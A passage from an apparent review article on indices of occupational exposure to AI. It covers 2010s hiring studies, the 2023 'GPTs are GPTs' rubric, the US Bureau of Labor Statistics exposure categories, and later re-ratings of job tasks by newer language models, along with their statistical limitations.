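| Suitability for machine learning | +4% | +7% | +1% |

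The Felten index did best, with results that held up under nearly every set of controls. Webb's results were less stable. The suitability for machine learning index failed the test, since even its link with AI hiring turned negative when the researchers compared workplaces in the same industry. They had expected something like this because the index includes tasks AI could not yet do. Such a forward-looking score may still prove right later, although the same could be said of almost any failed forecast.

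On the Felten index, the timing is also consistent with an effect of AI. Exposed workplaces did not cut their non-AI hiring between 2010 and 2014, but cut it by about 12% between 2014 and 2018, when advertisements for AI specialists rose sharply. On all three indices, exposed workplaces also dropped some skills from their job requirements and added others.

This negative result is tentative for several reasons. The Felten index explained only 2.6% of the variation in the growth of AI hiring, compared with 10% for a workplace's full mix of occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues measured job advertisements rather than employment, and when they converted one into the other, they estimated a 7% loss with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, which is compatible with no loss. The negative result also appears only when exposure is used as a proxy for adoption. Workplaces that hired more AI specialists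 tended to hire more people overall, presumably because growing firms do more of both.

Felten and colleagues chose their applications from areas where AI had made progress since 2010, and the hiring data cover the same years. The test was not a true forecast either, since nobody had these scores in 2010. The results do show that the index described the AI of the 2010s fairly well.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries, and concluded that AI was still too small to matter in the national figures. Their rough estimate that AI reduced hiring for non-AI jobs by about 1% in both finance and manufacturing supports this. One of their results does suggest an effect, with wages in occupations with high Felten scores growing about 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2018. That difference is nearly three times its standard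 error, but they ran 27 such comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

### Unemployment claims, 2010 to 2020

Frank and colleagues argued that employment figures can hide job losses. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires ten others who know the new software, employment stays the same but ten people have lost their jobs. They collected monthly data on unemployment benefits from every US state, sorted by the recipient's last occupation, and combined these with employment figures to estimate the risk that someone in a given occupation, state and month was receiving benefits.

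Individual scores explained very little of the variation in this risk. Arntz and colleagues' score explained the most, at 10.7%. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%, and the median for the newer indices was 2.7%.

Combining the scores seemed to work much better. A baseline model with each occupation's skills and education, plus the state, year and month, explained 57.9% of the variation. Adding the exposure scores raised this to 76.2%. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that each score captures a different part of exposure. That is plausible, since robots and software threaten different jobs and no single score covers both well.

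Overfitting could also explain this result. The analysis has 140,274 observations, but the benefits data divide workers into only about two dozen broad groups, such as sales or construction. With eleven scores, a regression has a lot of freedom to fit the differences between so few groups. For example, if construction workers often claim benefits because building projects end, the regression can find weights that give construction a high predicted risk, regardless of what the scores were designed to measure. Controlling for skills and education reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

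The fitted weights also make it hard to say that the combination of scores measures exposure to AI. On a common scale, Webb's robot score had a weight of +0.65 and computer use had +0.53, but Frey and Osborne's probability of automation had −0.32 and suitability for machine learning had −0.20. A higher probability of automation therefore lowers the combined model's predicted risk of unemployment if the other scores stay the same. The Felten score's weight changed from −0.14 to +0.01 when the researchers added their controls. Mixed signs are common when a regression contains many overlapping variables, and they don't make its predictions wrong.

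Frank and colleagues checked for overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit accidents in its data. They repeatedly fitted the model to nine tenths of the observations and predicted the remaining tenth, and the scores still improved the predictions. But such checks normally hold back observations at random. If Ohio's construction workers in March 2015 are held back, the model has usually been fitted to data on the same workers in February and April. The check therefore tests whether the model can fill gaps in a known period, which is much easier than predicting the next one.

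A real forecast would set the weights using data up to, say, 2015 and predict the later years. It would probably do worse, because the relationships changed. Occupations that used computers heavily had a growing risk of unemployment until 2016. The link then weakened, and it reversed in 2020, perhaps because people with computer jobs could work from home during the pandemic. Webb's and Brynjolfsson's scores also came out near the end of the period, so nobody could have used them to forecast unemployment for most of those years.

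Frank and colleagues say their study does not establish cause and effect, and they call for scores that researchers update every year and check against outcomes. Their finding about single scores is more secure, and it is a problem for governments and companies that plan around one index.

### Two centuries of technology

In the longest test so far, which covers about two hundred years, Liu et al. (2025) found that technology had consistently raised demand for occupations that needed more education, paid better and employed a larger share of women. Over that period, technology favoured the kinds of office and professional work that the Felten index now ranks as most exposed.

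Liu et al. use a model calibrated with the historical results to predict that, over the medium term, AI will reverse the old trend and favour occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. The historical evidence can support their account of how technology changes the demand for labour, but it contains no earlier case of such a reversal, so only data from after AI came into wide use can test that prediction.

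## 2023: scoring tasks for language models

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and none of the existing indices suited it well. Felten and colleagues' index, for example, gave language modelling the same weight as nine other uses of AI. In March 2023, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rubric written for language models alone. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. The title plays on two meanings of GPT, the name of OpenAI's family of models and economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine.

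### The rubric

Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. They imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop, and gave each task one of these labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time or lowers the quality. Repairing faulty products is an example, because it needs hands. Tasks that involve a lot of personal contact also belong here.
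- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot can halve the time by itself. Examples are translating, editing text, writing code and summarising documents of medium length.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** A chatbot alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would halve the time. Examples are searching a company's own records, looking up recent facts and summarising documents of more than 2,000 words.

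A fourth label covered tasks that need a system able to read or create images, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analysis.

They admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates. A task that takes 40% less time with AI is therefore scored as unexposed.

The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and left the rest to contractors who had experience reviewing answers from OpenAI's models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately labelled all 19,265 tasks in the database. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave the label to only about one task in seven. Based on the published figures, GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks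 that people labelled E1. Agreement was much better on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, at 82% compared with about 50% by chance.

### One occupation, three scores

Eloundou and colleagues summarised each occupation with three measures, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

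ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

For example, O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* page lists 17 tasks. The human raters' published scores are consistent with 13 tasks labelled E1, two E2 and two E0.

| Measure | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| α | 13 / 17 | 76.5% |
| β | (13 + 0.5 × 2) / 17 | 82.4% |
| ζ | (13 + 2) / 17 | 88.2% |

These scores give all 17 tasks equal weight, so following a confidentiality code counts as much as translating. An α of 76.5% means that 13 of the 17 tasks are directly exposed, not that a translator's working time falls by 76.5%. If all the tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time needed for those 13, the translator would save 38% of their working time.

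Translators are unusual because a chatbot alone can help with most of their exposed tasks. The human raters' scores for the average occupation were 14% for α, 30% for β and 46% for ζ, so most of the exposure depended on added software, some of which did not exist yet.

This also makes it hard to say which year's AI the index describes. α describes the chatbots of early 2023, which could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the previous year's events. ζ also covers software that the raters had to imagine, so it is partly a forecast. When chatbots become able to process long documents without additional software, some tasks move from E2 to E1, which raises α and β but leaves ζ unchanged. ζ rises only when AI becomes useful for a task that the raters had labelled E0.

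### 80% and 19%

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β, a weighted share that counts each task labelled E2 as half a task. An occupation with only E2 and E0 tasks therefore reaches 10% if a fifth of them are E2, and 50% only if all of them are.

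The 19% also depends heavily on the weight of 0.5 for E2 tasks. That weight was meant to reflect the extra investment that new software needs, but it is a round number, not an estimate. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed if E2 tasks have a weight of 0, and 49% do if the weight is 1. The version of the paper published in *Science* in 2024 gave a similar range. Its abstract, on GovAI's *GPTs are GPTs* page, puts the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected at 1.8% for language models with simple interfaces and just over 46% with added software.

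Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model could speed up about 15% of all tasks directly, and between 47% and 56% with added software. (The 47% is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's 47%, which was a share of jobs.) Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, or predict when firms would adopt it.

### The warnings in the paper

The raters knew a lot about language models but much less about most of the jobs. They often judged an activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to a casino cashier who hands over banknotes and to an online merchant who works entirely on a computer. Ignoring how important each task is to a job also produced what Eloundou and colleagues call "curious results", such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

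Slightly rewording GPT-4's instructions lowered average exposure in its ratings from 33% to 26%, so Eloundou and colleagues treated neither the human ratings nor GPT-4's as the truth. They also warned that the results covered only the United States, and that new capabilities could expose tasks that looked safe in 2023.

Their most serious warning was about the task-based approach. A job may require skills that no task list contains, and some tasks can only start once others are finished. If jobs do not break down into separate tasks, they wrote, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated."

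This is a problem because the order of tasks can matter as much as their number. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer research by Demirer and colleagues that models a job as a chain of steps, in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps. Suppose AI can do three of a job's six steps. The exposure score is 50% whichever three they are. If they are the first three, the work passes from AI to a person once. If they are the first, third and fifth, it passes between them five times, and the firm may decide that the savings aren't worth the trouble.

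### How the ranking changed after 2013

The 2023 scores differ greatly from Frey and Osborne's for some jobs and are about the same for others. This table uses ζ, the broadest of the three measures.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | ζ, 2023 | Who rated it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 100% | People |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 100% | People |
| Accountants | 0.94 | 100% | GPT-4 |
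| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0% | People and GPT-4 |

Writing and mathematics went from nearly safe to fully exposed, and dishwashing moved in the opposite direction. Accountancy was near the top both times. In general, exposure shifted from manual work towards well-paid desk work, but routine desk work was highly exposed both times. The 34 occupations with no exposed tasks include stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and short-order cooks. Average β was 6% in jobs that need little or no preparation, 47% in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, and 43% in jobs that need a master's degree or more.

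Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, describe this change as an inversion. They had language models break 1,961 of O*NET's work activities into 15,817 small steps and grouped steps with similar wording. Within each group, they averaged the 2013 exposure scores and the 2023 scores separately. Physical work with tools had the highest average in 2013 (0.70) and the lowest in 2023 (0.09), while planning and design rose from the lowest (0.29) to the second highest (0.50). Across nine groups, the rank correlation between the 2013 and 2023 scores was −0.75, where −1 would be a perfect reversal.

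That is weak evidence that the whole ranking reversed. There are only nine groups, and Gao and Huang reached that number by splitting one group into three with widely different exposure scores, which they say made the result clearer. The correlation also comes mostly from the four groups at the extremes. Among the other five, it is only −0.2, based on Gao and Huang's published averages.

For individual occupations, the correlation between the 2013 probabilities and Gao and Huang's 2026 index is −0.08, so the two rankings are almost unrelated, not opposite. Gao and Huang accept this, writing that the overall ranking "decouples rather than mirroring". Their better evidence is that, across 618 occupations, the 2013 probabilities tended to be lower in jobs with more language-based work, with a moderate correlation of −0.40.

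The 2023 rubric also differs in scope. It covers only language models and software built on them, so a dishwasher's score fell to zero simply because robots no longer counted. Gao and Huang reply that the choice of scope reflects what people at the time think AI can do. They also point out that the Felten index, which didn't use language models as raters, already put physical work near the bottom and planning near the top. But that index also left out robots, so it can't rule out scope as the explanation.

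Writing and other creative desk work rose in the exposure rankings, contrary to Frey and Osborne's prediction that it would stay safe from automation. Manual work fell mostly because the new indices measure exposure to language models, not to machines in general. The 2023 scores are therefore not a general ranking of automation risk, and roofers and dishwashers may still be at risk from other machines despite their low scores.

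### How the 2023 scores became a standard input

Lund and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, traced how universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments used the 2023 scores in studies between 2024 and 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard used the scores to choose which Danish occupations to follow in a study of chatbots. Klein Teeselink and Carey used β to analyse job advertisements in 39 countries. Manning and colleagues combined the scores with measures of workers' savings, age and transferable skills, and found that highly exposed workers were on average better able to cope with losing a job than other workers.

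Some studies rely on the scores indirectly. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, used the 2023 task ratings as one input to a measure based on actual use of its model. A Brookings study of career paths then cited Anthropic's measure and Manning and colleagues' work, but not the 2023 paper, so its readers would have to follow the references back two steps to find the original ratings and their limitations.

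Using the scores outside the United States adds another source of error, because they follow the American classification of occupations and researchers have to match each local job to its nearest American equivalent. The Danish study could include only occupations with a clear match. Serôdio's British study had to assume that jobs with corresponding titles involve the same work.

The 2023 task scores stayed the same while the technology improved. Lund and colleagues measured this improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one number. GPT-4 scored 126, and by June 2026 the best models scored roughly 159, about 26% higher.

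The gap is real, but the percentage means little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would be a rise from 26 to 59, or well over 100%. As a single number, the index also can't show which tasks AI has become better at. For both reasons, a 26% rise in the index doesn't justify raising every occupation's exposure by 26%. Finding out which exposure scores are out of date requires rating the tasks again, as several teams have since done with newer models.

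Lund and colleagues call static scores backwards-looking, a description that fits α better than ζ. A researcher who has only the 2023 ratings and needs to measure what AI could do in 2026 would probably do better with ζ. Many have used β instead because it was the 2023 paper's preferred measure.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

Projections staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already used Felten and colleagues' scores, and later the 2023 ones, internally to identify the occupations that AI was most likely to affect, according to the bureau's slides. On 27 August 2026 the bureau sorted 831 occupations into four categories of exposure to AI: low, moderate, high and very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* page explains how it combined five existing measures.

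Three of the five measures the Bureau used are theoretical, meaning they estimate what AI could do. These are the Felten index, the 2023 scores, and a measure by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, apply the 2023 rubric. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, are based on records of what people used AI for.

| Measure | What it scores | Vintage |
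|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Links between ten uses of AI and workers' abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether language models could halve the time for a task | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same, rated by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude on an occupation's tasks | 2025 for use, 2023 for task ratings |
| Microsoft | Use of Copilot for work activities | Mostly 2024, with some classification in 2025 |

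The Bureau first converted each measure into percentile ranks, so that an occupation with a rank of 0.8 scored higher than 80% of the others. For each occupation, it took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two based on use. A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians. Some measures did not cover every occupation, so the Bureau estimated the missing ranks for 75 occupations from the other measures and each occupation's broad group.

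The five sources are not independent, so combining them is less robust than their number suggests. Two of the three theoretical measures are based on the 2023 rubric, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks rated as exposed in 2023. If raters wrongly dismissed a task that year, the error can lower an occupation's rank on all three of these measures. Taking the median of the theoretical measures gives the rubric still more influence. If an occupation ranks at 0.9 on the Felten index and at 0.5 and 0.6 on the two rubric-based measures, the median is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the Felten rank were 0.7.

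Percentile ranks also don't show general progress in AI. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, the ranks and categories would stay the same. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, and the Bureau says it does not imply any absolute level of exposure.

The Bureau offers the categories as a way to compare occupations, mainly for people planning their careers. It says they do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI or replace workers. They also do not separate automation from assistance, and a low category does not mean a job is safe.

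It also acknowledges that the theoretical measures assume AI no more recent than mid-2023. Most of the five leave out image and video generation. The records of use may overrepresent early adopters. They also show what people asked the AI to do, but not whether those people worked in the occupation concerned. For example, a user who asks Claude to check a contract might be a lawyer or a tenant.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment separately. Its staff research the likely effects of AI on particular occupations and, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, generally adjust the projections conservatively, where the evidence is convincing. Forecasts can differ sharply for occupations in the same category. According to TechInformed, the "very high" category contains 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and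 web developers. Between 2025 and 2035, the Bureau expects employment to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, among customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4% among web developers.

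## 2025 and 2026: scoring the same jobs again with newer models

The simplest way to update an out-of-date index is to score the tasks again. This has become cheap because a language model can rate every task in O*NET without human raters. But the results are hard to interpret. If a task scored 0.5 in 2023 and scores 1 today, AI may have become better at it, or the new model may just tend to give higher scores than the old one.

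### One rubric, four raters

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much the scores depend on the model that assigns them. They had three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5) apply the 2023 rubric to the same task descriptions, and compared the results with GPT-4's. The estimated share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* The share of occupations rated at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%.

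Progress in AI can't explain most of this. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 both came out in 2025, yet Gemini produced the lowest estimate and Claude the highest, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

The models' scores differed most for white-collar jobs. GPT-4 scored economists' exposure at 10%, GPT-5 at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. Claude also gave high scores to jobs that involve managing others, from chief executive to factory supervisor, while Gemini gave them very low scores. Some of the difference probably comes from ambiguity in the question, since a rater has to decide whether, for example, drafting a supervisor's written feedback counts as supervising.

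Part of the increase since 2023 may be real. GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's, and Yin attributes some of the difference to newer models having information about recent AI. However, GPT-4's scores matched recorded AI use most closely. The Financial Times suggests that the newer scores may fit AI use in 2028 better, which nobody can check yet.

The choice of model used to score jobs also affects the results of employment research. When Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis with each model's scores, the size of the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold. In a comparison of US counties, the estimate ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one, depending on the model. They warn that using an old rubric with a new model introduces "systematic bias relative to the original scores", and recommend that studies report results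 from several models.

### Rankings are steadier than levels

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three companies, released between 2024 and 2026, rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. They counted an activity as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time, rather than half. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. The rankings were much more alike, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models.

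Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes to the rating process disturb the ranking most. In this table, 1 would mean an identical ranking.

| What differs between two sets of ratings | Agreement on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same model, run again) | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.75 |
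| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Replacing one Google model with its successor therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports a similar problem. Older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors, as one would expect if AI had improved. But the correlation between old and new versions' scores for whole jobs was only 0.54 for one family of models and 0.36 for another, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies.

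Northwestern describes the rankings in Yin and colleagues' study as barely correlated, which is much weaker agreement than Henseke and colleagues found. One reason may be that Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities, while the 2023 rubric has the rater choose a single label. When Henseke and colleagues had a model use that rubric, its agreement with its own earlier ratings was only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

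High correlations can also be misleading, because any competent rater will score roofing and bookkeeping differently. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three recent models rated 17,951 tasks with a different rubric. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 scores across all tasks, but only around 0.4 among tasks that passed a filter for physical work. Some disagreement is natural because the two rubrics measure different things, but most of the apparent agreement came from separating physical work from the rest.

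In Henseke and colleagues' data, averaging the ratings of all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96. But the models may all have been trained on the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, and averaging can't remove an error they share. Newer models were also trained on text about how people use AI, so their higher ratings may partly reflect adoption.

### The same raters, four stages of AI

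Another solution is to keep the raters the same and change the AI they imagine. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) does this for four stages of AI. The figures here come from the November 2026 version.

They began by having a language model split O*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each one's share of the task's time. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering documents, computing taxable income and talking to the client. They then kept the subtasks fixed, and three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated every subtask at every stage. The ratings cover how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. Averaged over a task's subtasks, these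 give three percentages, and the task's score is:

exposure = (time saved + share AI can finish alone + (100 − share where people keep an advantage)) / 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a tax return and finish 40% of the work alone, and people kept an advantage in 30% of it, the score would be (60 + 40 + (100 − 30)) / 3, or about 57. For the first two ratings, each model gave one answer based on the technology alone and another that allowed for costs, regulation and organisational obstacles. Dominski and colleagues used the lower answer, so their score reflects both what AI can do and the obstacles to using it.

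| Stage | First widely available | In wide use at work | Average exposure (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | | | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

Computer programmers' exposure rose the most, by 65 points, while dishwashers' rose by only 9. The same models rated all four stages, so a model that always scores high has little effect on the change. However, OpenAI's model gave the highest scores of the three for the first stage and the lowest for the last, while Anthropic's did the reverse, so their estimates of how much agents had added differed a lot.

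Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with a survey of how many workers in 141 occupations use generative AI. The rise in exposure over all four stages had a correlation of 0.71 with adoption, compared with 0.57 for the level of exposure at the agent stage, which supports their decision to use the change. But the broadest of the 2023 measures (ζ) already had a correlation of 0.73. The rise from chatbots to reasoning models alone had the highest correlation, 0.77, so the much more elaborate method tracked AI use only slightly better than ζ did.

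### Fewer young workers where exposure rose

Dominski and colleagues then asked whether employment had changed more in occupations whose exposure had risen more. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of about 60,000 households, and compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023:

change in outcome = β × rise in exposure + effect of workforce characteristics + effect of the period + error

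The characteristics include age, sex, race, education and region. β is the additional change in an occupation whose exposure rose one standard deviation (about 12 points) more than another's. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. This table gives β for the number of workers, in log points, which are close to percentages for values this small.

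| Group | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | 1.5 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | 1.9 |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.8 | 2.6 |
| Under 30, with a bachelor's degree | −2.9 | 3.5 |
| 30 to 49 | +0.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 to 49, with a bachelor's degree | +4.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 to 64 | −0.8 | 1.9 |

Total employment did not clearly fall, but the number of workers under 30 did, mostly among those without a degree. Their unemployment rate did not rise. The survey counts unemployed people under their last occupation, so layoffs would have raised that rate. Dominski and colleagues therefore conclude that employers probably hired fewer young people rather than laying them off. Among graduates of all ages, unemployment in these occupations rose by about half a percentage point, even though more graduates aged 30 to 49 were working in them.

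The share of part-time workers fell by 0.7 percentage points. Average working time rose by 12 minutes a week, mostly because there were fewer part-timers. Average pay rose by about 2%, but people with similar characteristics did not earn more than before, so the increase reflects an older and more educated workforce.

Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the estimated decline among young workers, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical jobs, where exposure rose most, account for 2%. About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations with below-average rises in exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. Anything unrelated to AI that helped those occupations after 2023 would therefore make AI look more harmful.

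Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. The same comparison for periods that ended before ChatGPT's release gives −0.7 for workers under 30, which suggests the decline was not simply an earlier trend continuing. Remote work is a more serious problem, because jobs that are often done remotely also tend to be exposed to AI, and remote work may make employers less willing to train beginners. Controlling for both the amount of remote work and its change shrinks the estimate from −8.2 to −4.7, with a standard error of 2.8. The timing is also uncertain. The estimate is −3.2 for the three years to the end of 2025 and −8.2 for the three years to the first quarter of 2026, but each has a standard error of 2.7, so some of the difference may be noise.

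Using the new index made little difference to this finding. The rise in exposure up to the reasoning stage has a correlation of 0.98 with the rise up to the agent stage, so adding agents hardly changed which occupations counted as most affected. Using the 2023 scores gives an even larger decline among young workers, of 10.3 log points. One objection to the new scores is that models rating the AI of 2023 with hindsight might have been influenced by later news about jobs. That objection doesn't apply to the 2023 scores, because GPT-4 rated the tasks before that news appeared.

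In a second analysis, Dominski and colleagues change each occupation's score in the quarter when a new stage came into wide use. They estimate a decline of 5.1 log points for workers under 30, with a standard error of 2.1.

### An index that reads the news

Mouchel and colleagues built their index so that new evidence can change the scores. Seven language models rate each task. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run the same versions years later. For each task, a search program gives the models up to five relevant extracts from about 32,000 news articles from January 2025 to June 2026 and 21,000 research abstracts. The models also receive six facts about the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion. They must split the task into steps and base their rating on the step that takes the most time.

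They also have to imagine a newer AI, one that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's account but has no special connection to the firm's internal systems.

Mouchel (2026) argued in an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, that evidence makes the ratings a better guide to what AI can do in practice. The newer index only partly supports this. Giving the models the extracts, facts and instructions reduced the number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. It also brought occupations' scores somewhat closer to recorded use of Claude, but it did not make the models better overall at identifying the individual tasks people use Claude for. The experiment added all of these at once, so it can't show how much the news itself contributed.

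Mouchel and colleagues publish one version that averages the seven models equally and another that they calibrate to Claude use. In the calibrated version, a task's score is a weighted average:

score = sum over models of (weight × model's rating)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A fitting procedure chooses them to bring the scores as close as possible to recorded use. Only 7.6% of tasks had any recorded use, so the procedure gave the largest weight, 0.51, to Qwen3, the model with the lowest ratings. Two other models got a weight of zero. If Qwen3 rates a task 0 and the other six models rate it 1, the calibrated score is 0.49, while the equally weighted average is 0.86.

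Calibration makes the index harder to compare over time. Qwen3's weight varied between 0.50 and 0.63 depending on how many tasks with recorded use went into the fit. As people use Claude for more tasks, the weights could change, and a task's score could then change even if its evidence and the models' ratings of it had not. Usage-based scores also depend on which platform the data comes from. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that switching platforms changed an estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9. Mouchel and colleagues recommend their uncalibrated version for measuring what AI can do.

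### How much should a task count if AI still needs other software?

AI could halve the time some tasks take, but only with added software, a connection to the firm's systems or the ability to interpret images. The 2023 rubric gives each of these tasks half a point, and the number of exposed workers depends even more on this value. Mouchel and colleagues tried other values and recalculated the number of workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

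| Credit for these tasks | 2023 scores (GPT-4) | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The calibrated index suggests that exposure has fallen since 2023 at half credit, from 36.2 million workers to 30.1 million, but has risen with no credit. This is because six of the seven new models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did, but they placed only 12% to 24% of tasks in the partial-credit group, compared with GPT-4's 41%. The new counts also depend less on the choice of credit. From the top row to the bottom, the 2023 count grows more than thirteenfold, while the uncalibrated new count grows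 about three and a half times.

How much credit is right depends on the purpose of the index, as Mouchel and colleagues argue, but their claim that no data can settle it is slightly too strong. Researchers can use surveys to suggest a weight for predicting current use. Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight that best fits British workers' reports of their own AI use, and got about a third for their main model, although for six of the nine models the data were also compatible with a half. But a government planning ten years of retraining can't use such surveys to decide how much to count software that doesn't exist yet.

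### The OECD's nine domains

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of each occupation in nine cognitive, social and physical domains, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The OECD intends the measure to help assess AI's effects over the next five to ten years.

Suppose a job needs level 3 in language and level 4 in handling objects, and AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in handling objects. AI meets the language requirement but falls two levels short in the other domain. If robots later reach level 3 in handling objects, researchers can update AI's level in that domain for every occupation without having thousands of tasks rated again. Felten and colleagues' first index had a similar advantage.

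Because the domains are separate, the measure can also show what kind of AI an occupation is exposed to, which Frey and Osborne's single probability could not. The OECD found that language and reasoning systems matter most for some occupations, and robotics and machine vision for others. Office and administrative support most closely matches current AI capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

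The measure's simplicity makes it less detailed. Two occupations with the same requirements in all nine domains have the same gap, even if AI already does the tasks in one well and not those in the other. The gap also wouldn't reflect AI's progress within a level until AI reached the next one. And experts still have to agree on AI's level in each domain, so a change in their standards could look like a change in AI.

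### What a comparable series would need

A useful series of exposure scores would separate progress in AI from changes in the question, the raters and the jobs, which requires keeping the wording of the tasks and the rubric fixed. Mouchel and colleagues used a new rubric as well as new models, so they can't tell how much of the difference between their scores and GPT-4's reflects progress since 2023.

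The series also needs several raters, and it should report each rater's results as well as the average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does something like this for the 2023 scores, using the median rank from six published measures, three based on people's ratings and three on GPT-4's ratings. Whenever the raters change, the new ones also have to score the AI of earlier years. Suppose GPT-4 scored a job at 0.30 in 2023 and a newer model scores it at 0.50 today. If the newer model gives the job 0.42 when it rates the AI of 2023, then 0.12 of the increase comes from the change of rater and 0.08 from better AI. It would help to run the old rater again too, which is easier with open-weight models because a company can't withdraw them.

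Finally, researchers need to publish every version of an exposure measure with its date and keep the old ones. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to do this automatically. It rates a task again only when the search finds different extracts for it, so anyone can trace a new rating to the evidence.

Even a series that did all this would have to account for changes in O*NET. The 2023 scores covered 19,265 tasks, and Mouchel and colleagues' index covers 18,796. O*NET's ratings of the abilities, skills and knowledge that occupations require have also changed. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) tracked them from 2011 to 2025. Within occupations, the required proficiency tended to rise for the capabilities most exposed to AI, while the more exposed occupations came to need a narrower range of capabilities overall. An index based on abilities,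 such as Felten and colleagues', could therefore change with each O*NET release even if AI did not.

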